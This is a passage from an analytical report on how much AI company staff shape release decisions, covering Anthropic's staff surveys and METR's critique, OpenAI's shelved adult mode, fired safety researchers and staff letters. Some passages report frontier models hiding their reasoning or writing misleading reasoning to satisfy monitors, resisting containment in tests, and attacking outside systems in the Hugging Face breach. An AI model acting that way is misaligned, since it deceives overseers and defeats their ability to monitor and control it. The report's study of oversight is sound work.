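Management therefore made the decision at its own discretion, and no blocking criterion required it. Tests by assigned reviewers presumably supplied much of the evidence about the model's abilities, since executives would otherwise have had little basis for treating it differently from earlier models. But management could have decided from those results without any employee arguing for it.

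Anthropic also reviewed the model before using it widely itself. The system card describes a 24-hour internal alignment review of an early version, the first the company had held before such a deployment, meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Holding the review before many employees depended on the model was useful, though a day is short for finding behaviour that appears only in long tasks. The review concerned internal use, not public release, and employees went on to use the model, so it is not evidence that reviewers caused the later restriction.

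Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos three months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain the decision, but weak competition might. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, thezvi judged it still weaker than Mythos. Anthropic could hold back its strongest model for some months without a competitor overtaking it, so the restriction does not show what the company would do if competitors were closer.

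### OpenAI's adult mode

Employees whose jobs did not include reviewing releases seem to have played a larger part in the decision about adult mode, a planned setting that would have let ChatGPT give erotic answers to adults. Sam Altman announced it in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* reports that employees and investors worried about the risks to minors, unhealthy emotional dependence, and whether the feature suited a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity.

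OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed "Adult Mode" before the company halted it, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Business Today (2026) reported that debates within the company about dropping the plan entirely had also contributed to a delay. But OpenAI did not drop the plan when its advisers rejected it, so their unanimous objection was not enough by itself.

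OpenAI's age-checking system also posed a practical problem because it mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so at that error rate the system would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. An objection based on this figure is much harder to dismiss than a general dislike of erotic chatbots.

Several other explanations also fit the decision. OpenAI was concentrating on its core products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Android Authority noted that an earlier delay to adult mode had reportedly made room for more urgent work. OpenAI probably had much less to lose by giving up a side project than a new flagship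 model, and it could revive the project later.

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* relays that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. This is the most direct claim of staff influence in any of these cases, but it goes back to the Financial Times and its anonymous sources, as do the other accounts of the decision. OpenAI confirmed that the feature was on hold, and it reportedly wanted to study the long-term effects of such chats before deciding what to do. Employees who had opposed the feature would have had some reason to tell a reporter that their resistance mattered.

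The case also shows a problem with the test for influence. If the employees' and the investors' objections were each enough to stop the feature, removing one group's objections would not have changed the decision. Neither group would then pass the test, although it would be odd to conclude that nobody's objections mattered. The employees' objections probably contributed to the decision, but the published accounts don't show whether they were necessary.

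### Persuading management and overruling it

OpenAI's statement that safety findings stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with at least three explanations. A fixed rule may have required executives to stop the launch. Reviewers may have persuaded executives who had wanted to launch. Or executives may already have had doubts for commercial or political reasons, and the findings gave them a good way to explain the decision. Staff had influence in the first two cases, but they could have stopped the launch against management's wishes only in the first, and only if management could not waive the rule.

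The first account is unlikely, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A cancellation that leadership supports does not show what happens when leadership and the reviewers disagree. If Jain had wanted to cancel the launch and Altman had insisted on going ahead, the public would have learned much more about the reviewers' power, whatever the outcome.

OpenAI executives abandoned a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the tests went badly, which is still reasonable evidence that reviewers had real authority. The executives probably depended on reviewers for most of what they knew about the model's deception, and Aghion and Tirole would expect advice to prevail under that condition.

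Companies also choose which decisions to announce. Announcing a cancelled launch can make a developer look careful, particularly the day before its executives go to the White House, but disclosing a launch that went ahead over reviewers' objections has no such benefit. Newspapers tend to report the warnings that management wrongly ignored, and companies tend to report the ones they followed, so neither set of cases shows how often management follows reviewers' advice.

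Adult mode came closest to a real conflict, because dropping it meant breaking Altman's public promise to release it. But investors sided with the employees who opposed it, and investors can refuse to put more money into a company that ignores them.

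## A staff survey used as release evidence at Anthropic

In February 2026, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model was still below a dangerous level of ability in AI research. The model had done so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that the results could no longer show it was below that level. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, could support their doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra with test results.

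### Why the tests no longer settled the question

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could do the entire job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. That job includes managing vague projects that last for weeks, so a model that could do only most of the short tasks would not qualify. Anthropic worries that AI that does AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk couldn't keep up.

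Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that, in one test, the model made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and 190 times faster with standard scaffolding. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. On another set of research tasks, the model scored 0.61, just over Anthropic's limit of 0.6.

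A model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do a researcher's job, but a model that passes may still be bad at parts of the job they don't cover. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of them, Anthropic had to rely on people's impressions of how it handled long, complicated work.

The staff survey also avoided a weakness in the tests, because employees' opinions didn't depend on the evaluation software. Anthropic acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it, though the company thought the risk of distortion was small.

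### What Anthropic asked and what staff answered

Earlier surveys focused on the employees who used Anthropic's models most. This time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, which would make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic recognised that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well either.

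The main question was whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 respondents said this was unlikely, defined in the survey as a chance below 50%. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Five people, or 31%, had therefore given an answer that suggested the model was at or near the threshold. Several of them seemed to contradict this elsewhere in the survey, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that they gained very little from it in their own work. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

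The employees also estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half thought it had doubled their output or more. Some had seen it finish, with some help, a task in less than a day that would take an entry-level researcher a week. But they also found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was bad at revising its plans when it learned something new. These comments are arguably more useful than the count of answers, because colleagues can check them against what the model does.

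Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold, though it would have expected "many", from most or all of its research areas. It could therefore decide what five yes answers out of 16 meant after seeing them. The company admitted that its case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any previous model, and that models in the near future would very probably be able to cross it.

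Later in February, Anthropic cited the survey again in its *Risk Report* (2026) to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic did not repeat the original split there, and wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It did disclose that some participants had been using earlier versions of the model.

### METR's criticisms

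METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed this part of the report. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

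One of METR's significant objections was to the answer scale. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 2% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to choose the same option. Fifteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low. In the earlier example of two companies, the more cautious one would not launch a model with more than a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Its executives could not have used this survey to determine whether a model exceeded that limit. METR proposed adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

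METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions well. Running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI and their own work. It was especially sceptical that people could predict how much a model they had barely used could improve with better software. On the task of speeding up code, for example, new scaffolding alone more than doubled the model's result, and an employee who had never seen that scaffolding would have had little reason to expect such a gain.

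Even a perfectly accurate answer would have covered only part of the danger. AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher, if it did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of the research.

METR considered the survey's wording a minor problem. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told employees in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, the company's next safety level. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could easily tell which answer the company expected and that the other answer might mean more work before a launch.

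METR saw another minor problem in the follow-up, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of what they said.

Contacting only those five could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. If, hypothetically, each of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had a one-in-ten chance of changing their mind when asked to reconsider, there would be about a 69% chance of at least one switching to yes, but Anthropic never asked them. The company had good reason to query contradictory answers, but it could have done so for everybody, including anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported a huge gain in productivity.

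One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who thought the model was below the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate and graded it a significant problem in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection. METR (2026) published both in May and recommended the original.

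METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. So the employees were probably right about the model, but the survey did little to show that. In February, when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, it did not yet have the evidence from public use.

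Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. The two organisations were still piloting the arrangement, and METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a review. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed a critical review to appear. METR was also free to say publicly that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if none had been published. A reviewer that needs the company's permission to publish still has some reason to soften its criticism, although METR's main finding was not mild.

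### How much the answers can show

METR listed the sample of 16 as a further minor weakness. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share p of all similar employees would answer that the model meets the threshold, and that Anthropic picks 15 of them at random. The chance that none of the 15 gives that answer is

(1 − p)^15

The chance of getting 0 out of 15 falls to 5% when the true share, p, is about 18%. A higher share would make that result even less likely, so 18% is the 95% upper bound. The bound depends a good deal on how the answers are counted.

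| Answers counted | "Threshold met" | 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say so |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | About 55% |
| After the follow-up, with the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | About 26% |
| After the follow-up, direct answers only | 0 of 15 | About 18% |

The follow-up lowers the bound much more than the treatment of the missing answer does. Readers can conclude that few employees thought the model met the threshold only if they trust the follow-up. Otherwise, they can't rule out that half did. All three figures assume random sampling, but Anthropic chose its participants deliberately, so the real uncertainty is greater.

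Moreover, these limits describe employees' opinions rather than the model's abilities. If Opus 4.6 could have done the job with software that nobody had built yet, all 16 people might have been wrong for the same reason. Surveying 1,600 people would then have measured the same mistaken opinion more precisely. A larger sample, which METR recommended, reduces the effect of chance in choosing whom to ask, but it does not give respondents better information.

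### The survey of Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic reported a survey of 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with those respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6. This time it published the answers without that discussion.

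Five out of 18 is 28%, close to the 31% who had first given such answers about Opus 4.6. Yet Mythos Preview was considerably more capable by Anthropic's own measures, and employees' typical estimate of their productivity gain had risen from twofold to roughly fourfold. Samples this small could easily miss a real change in opinion, and the two surveys may have worded the question differently. Employees may also expect more of an entry-level researcher as models take over the simpler parts of the job. If so, the share who answer yes could stay much the same while the models improve, and Anthropic would get little warning from the survey that a model was about to cross the threshold.

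Anthropic concluded that the results were "consistent with" Mythos Preview being unable to replace a researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether they were inconsistent with the model being able to, and he thought they weren't. (His sentence contained a stray "not", which a reader corrected.) His objection is reasonable, because a model that could replace researchers in only some areas might well produce five yes answers out of 18. But Anthropic had said of the Opus 4.6 survey that it would expect many yes answers from nearly all areas if a model had crossed the threshold, and five is not many. The result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

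The new survey met some of METR's criticisms, but Anthropic may have finished it before METR first sent a list of its objections on 25 March. The survey had no selective follow-up, but its sample was only two people larger. Anthropic did not publish the wording of the questions or how long participants had used the model. It also again reported the answers relative to a 50% chance, so readers still could not tell whether the other 13 people thought the chance was 40% or close to zero.

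Anthropic dealt more fully with the danger that AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. It estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would make overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace of progress would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger than those staff reported. METR's doubts about self-reported productivity matter less here. If Anthropic's estimate of how productivity affects progress is about right, employees could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion.

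By this time the survey was only a small part of the argument. Anthropic said its conclusion rested mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had talked to employees, watched how their research was going, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement, and was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

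Staff can say far more in an informal conversation than by choosing between three answers, and they may speak more freely. But the officer decides whom to talk to and which remarks matter. METR could find the miscounted answer in the Opus 4.6 survey because the survey had a fixed question and a count. A similar mistake in somebody's overall impression would have been much harder to find.

Anthropic also looked into several claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. The company acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. METR had found much the same fault in the follow-up to the earlier survey.

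By August Anthropic had a scored test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, a more powerful internal model. Trends are easier to see with a test the company can repeat on every model than with a survey of different people each time, at least until the models pass that test too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was by then seeing signs that automated research was accelerating. Zvi also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

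### Giving evidence and taking part in the decision

Anthropic describes both surveys as asking employees to judge what a model could do, not whether the company should release it. An employee who thought Opus 4.6 was far below the threshold might still have opposed the launch, for instance because the tests had been rushed, but Anthropic did not design the survey to collect that view. Respondents supplied evidence for the decision, which the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made.

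Even a unanimous yes would probably not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed security protections, which it already had, and a written case explaining the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and how the company had reduced them. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write reports to this standard for more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold, so that its safeguards would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch. If all 16 employees had answered yes, Anthropic might have had to delay the release by a few days until that report was ready.

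This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold, and it probably protected the public better than a stricter reading of the survey would have. It also meant the employees' answers could change very little. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, people without a vote gain real authority when the boss depends on what they know. Anthropic depended on its staff for information about long research tasks, but it kept control over how to interpret their answers, because it chose whom to question again and how to summarise the result.

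A few procedural changes would have given the respondents more power without giving them a vote. If they had approved the summary before Anthropic published it, the person who never answered directly could have objected to being counted. Anthropic could also have announced beforehand that, say, four yes answers out of 16 would count as crossing the threshold. The first answers would then have met that condition, and the company would have had to justify setting them aside before treating the model as below the threshold.

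## What AI workers report and what happens when they object

Anthropic wrote the questions for its staff surveys and interpreted the answers itself. Independent researchers have asked technology workers more broadly what happened after they raised a concern about a product. The three most detailed studies collected evidence between 2019 and about 2022, so they describe the industry roughly as it was before ChatGPT.

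### Ethics staff and launch dates

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of them worked on making AI products fairer or more accountable. More than half did this work alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs.

Most workers in Rakova and colleagues' study described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or legal risk. Some invoked that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed, and their results led their companies to create full-time teams. The volunteers therefore influenced their companies, but Rakova and colleagues don't report that their work changed any launches.

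They also ran a conference workshop in which 13 small groups discussed a typical AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants already had a strong interest in the subject, so their recommendation is better evidence of what such staff lacked than of how well a veto would work.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and willing to help. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because leadership set the dates and product managers controlled the time and money. One former engineer recalled that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.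 Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when large changes were hardest to make. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined while a product was being designed.

Many ethics staff changed how they argued. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. An intern had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing its product down, and he never saw proof that strong. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they needed to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Without a required score, ethics staff had no criterion for blocking a team's work, so the team could continue unless they persuaded it to stop.

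The staff also took a personal risk. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the person who would find a fault just before a launch. He would have had to tell the team to cancel the launch, with neither the seniority to make that decision nor any protection if managers objected. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

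Managers may not notice any of this. One director who spoke to Ali and colleagues worked at a large company that academics had publicly criticised several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

Neither study counts how often ethics staff changed a launch. The closest figure comes from a survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That 80% would include an auditor who had only one of fifty recommendations ignored, so the figure does not show that companies ignore most of the advice they get.

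### What engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers in general rather than ethics staff. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. When asked an open question about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, the engineers most often mentioned military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

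The engineers tried many ways of acting on their concerns, with very different results.

| What the worker did | The concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault | Errors in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| Proposed a technical fix | Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client refused, a manager threatened to fire the worker, and the worker quit |
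| Gave a business reason | A project to identify people from their faces | The project switched to checking whether two pictures showed the same person |
| Refused and dared a manager to fire him | A rushed update to hospital software | Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| Resigned | A client's project | The client cancelled it |
| Turned down a contract | A project the worker thought unethical | The company hired someone else |

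The hospital case comes closest to influence on a release. The worker told his manager that the update could endanger patients and that he would not do the work. Widder and colleagues report that management reassessed the update, but they do not report that management cancelled it, and the account comes only from the worker.

The size of the request mattered a great deal. Engineers could often get a bug fixed, because the company also wanted the product to work. Challenging a feature that a manager had asked for was harder, and challenging a whole product or business was hardest. One engineer at a payday lender thought raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to shut down the company. This suggests that AI staff will find it easier to get a particular fault fixed before a launch than to persuade a developer not to release such powerful models at all.

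Money and immigration status also affected what people felt able to do. Some could refuse work because they had savings or no dependants. Others held visas that would have required them to find new work quickly or leave the country if they lost their jobs. Several engineers who objected described anxiety and depression afterwards.

Widder and colleagues looked for people with ethical concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a more recent survey of 421 developers, which researchers in Oslo published in January 2026 using answers collected in 2024. Over half had felt regret about the social effects of a project at their current company, but 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Answers to a hypothetical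 question may not predict what people would do, but these suggest that regret seldom leads to refusal.

The job market may have made refusal harder since 2022. One of Widder's interviewees remembered that even after the 2008 crash, every developer he knew who lost a job found another within a week or two. In 2026, the founder of a software company told IT Brew that developers feared they would not find another job. This probably matters less to a leading AI researcher, whom competitors would gladly hire, than to an ordinary programmer at the same company.

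### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The reasons are disputed, and the firings are the most closely reported recent case of possible retaliation against AI staff.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of deception or rule-breaking. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

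On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called them into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

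The three report being given different explanations. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact when two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

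OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three safety researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

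Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who were not critics. One way to check would be to find out whether other employees used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs. Some may well have, since Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But employers usually keep personnel matters private, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

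OpenAI had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of future AI systems, and Pavel Izmailov had done so before moving to another team. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety researchers may be losing their jobs because they criticise the company, or because they talk to outsiders more than other employees do and so have more chances to break a confidentiality rule.

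After the dismissals, the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The claim is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but it is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will avoid more than the rules require. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors, which would reduce this problem.

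No published account reports that the three researchers changed a release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after The Information's story. Its research leaders later agreed in principle with the letter that companies should commit to keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and it did so in November. But Sam Altman had made that promise on 12 September, before the firings, so the letter may have made no difference.

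### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that in November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. They said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

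Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some researchers and employees feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back a model even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a strong objection to treating release as the only important decision, because an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach, and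 an employee who prevents a launch may not stop the company from using the model for its own research.

Staff concerns may have been why the models had not been released, but failed safety tests, unfinished products or executives' own doubts would explain it equally well. Mills describes a debate that was still going on, and none of the sources she quotes identifies a launch that employees stopped.

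### Who speaks and who stays silent

The number of anonymous sources in a news story is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies have 8,000 employees between them. If 1% thought the newest models too dangerous to release, that would be 80 people, and a reporter could get 25 sources by finding fewer than a third of them. A reporter could also get 25 sources if most employees held this view. Some of the people Mills spoke to worked outside the two companies.

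As with Bard, satisfied employees have less reason to speak up, which can make the testimony too negative. But frightened employees also stay silent, and if there are many of them, the testimony may be too mild. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews. Many declined, and some of them mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who agreed did not allow recording.

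According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), staff at AI companies may hold back from outside reviewers, even if nobody threatens them, because they may all gain financially when the company deploys a model or its market value rises. Legal worries may also deter them. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover.

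Staff may not trust internal reporting either. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign appeal, draws on interviews to report that many current and former employees of leading AI companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's system. One expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using it. Outsiders would find such retaliation very hard to detect.

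A broad anonymous survey would help to separate satisfied employees from frightened ones. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It plans to check that respondents really work there by asking about small details that only insiders would know. Some companies may not welcome this kind of contact with their employees. One sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign that asked staff about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

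### Letters and resignations

Acting together lowers the risk to each employee and makes employees harder to ignore. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examined 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and argued that such action can counter a company's drive for growth and profit. The most powerful example at an AI developer so far was not about a release.

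In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned, and most of the board left. According to Silicon, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had reportedly played a key role in removing Altman but later supported his return. The threat was credible because nearly everyone had signed and another employer was ready to hire them, and it made it much harder for the board to keep to its decision.

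However, staff pressure does not always favour caution. OpenAI directors who consider overruling the chief executive on a release now know that most employees once sided with him against the board.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatures are better evidence of widespread concern than the anonymous interviews, because they can be counted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. OpenAI's pause covered some of Astra's training, so the letter may have indirectly delayed a release. But the companies were also investigating how their models had attacked outside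 systems, which would have been reason enough to pause. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so any effect of the letter on its training plans was limited.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 7 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Two colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of his claims under their own names. Within a week, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Coxon's resignation drew a lot of attention and may have hurried them, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already supported voluntary steps to slow down in a post the day before Coxon's announcement.

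| Staff action | Decision it may have changed | A release? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of November 2023 | OpenAI brought Altman back | No | Some directors changed their minds |
| Letter of July 2026 | Pauses in training | Only indirectly | The Hugging Face breach |
| Coxon's resignation | Executives' support for pacing | No | The July letter and Pachocki's post |
| Letter from the three dismissed researchers | OpenAI's use of outside assessors | No | Altman's earlier promise |
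| Objections to ChatGPT's adult mode | OpenAI shelved the feature | Yes | Investors, faulty age checks and other priorities |

Adult mode is the only clear release decision among these cases.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because many people in them want to do the right thing. He also thinks executives fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. His argument fits Hirschman's view that the threat to leave gives complaints their force. However, Wiblin is openly campaigning for more pressure on the companies, and one of his main examples concerns legislation. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI bill, and promised to rewrite part of it after public criticism. This shows that Anthropic responds to criticism, but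 not whether it does so for fear of losing staff or for fear of bad publicity.

The fear of losing staff is likely to affect a release only if enough people might leave. In the earlier example of testers who flag models, launching despite a flag gained the less cautious company about 0.13 times the profit from a sound launch. If each researcher who resigned cost the company 0.02 times that profit, six resignations would cost 0.12 and the executives would still launch, but seven would cost 0.14 and they would wait. No researcher could stop the launch alone, and six who resigned together would give up their jobs without delaying it. A letter helps because people can see how many others have signed before they risk anything. The 2023 signatories threatened to leave, but press accounts of the July 2026 letter describe only a call for slower development.

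Staff may also find it harder to organise such a threat against a profitable launch than it was to bring back a popular chief executive. Employees who own shares stand to lose money if the company delays its best model. An Anthropic researcher who asked colleagues to threaten to resign over a release in late 2026 would have been doing so just after the company went public.

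## Experiments on being heard and on taking advice

Interviews with employees who say their leaders listened before a launch can't establish whether their input influenced the decision, because nobody can check what the company would have done without it. In an experiment, the researcher can decide beforehand whether participants' input will change the decision. Psychologists have used such experiments to study how people feel after giving their views, and how much a decision-maker's opinion changes after hearing someone else's.

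### Speaking after the decision

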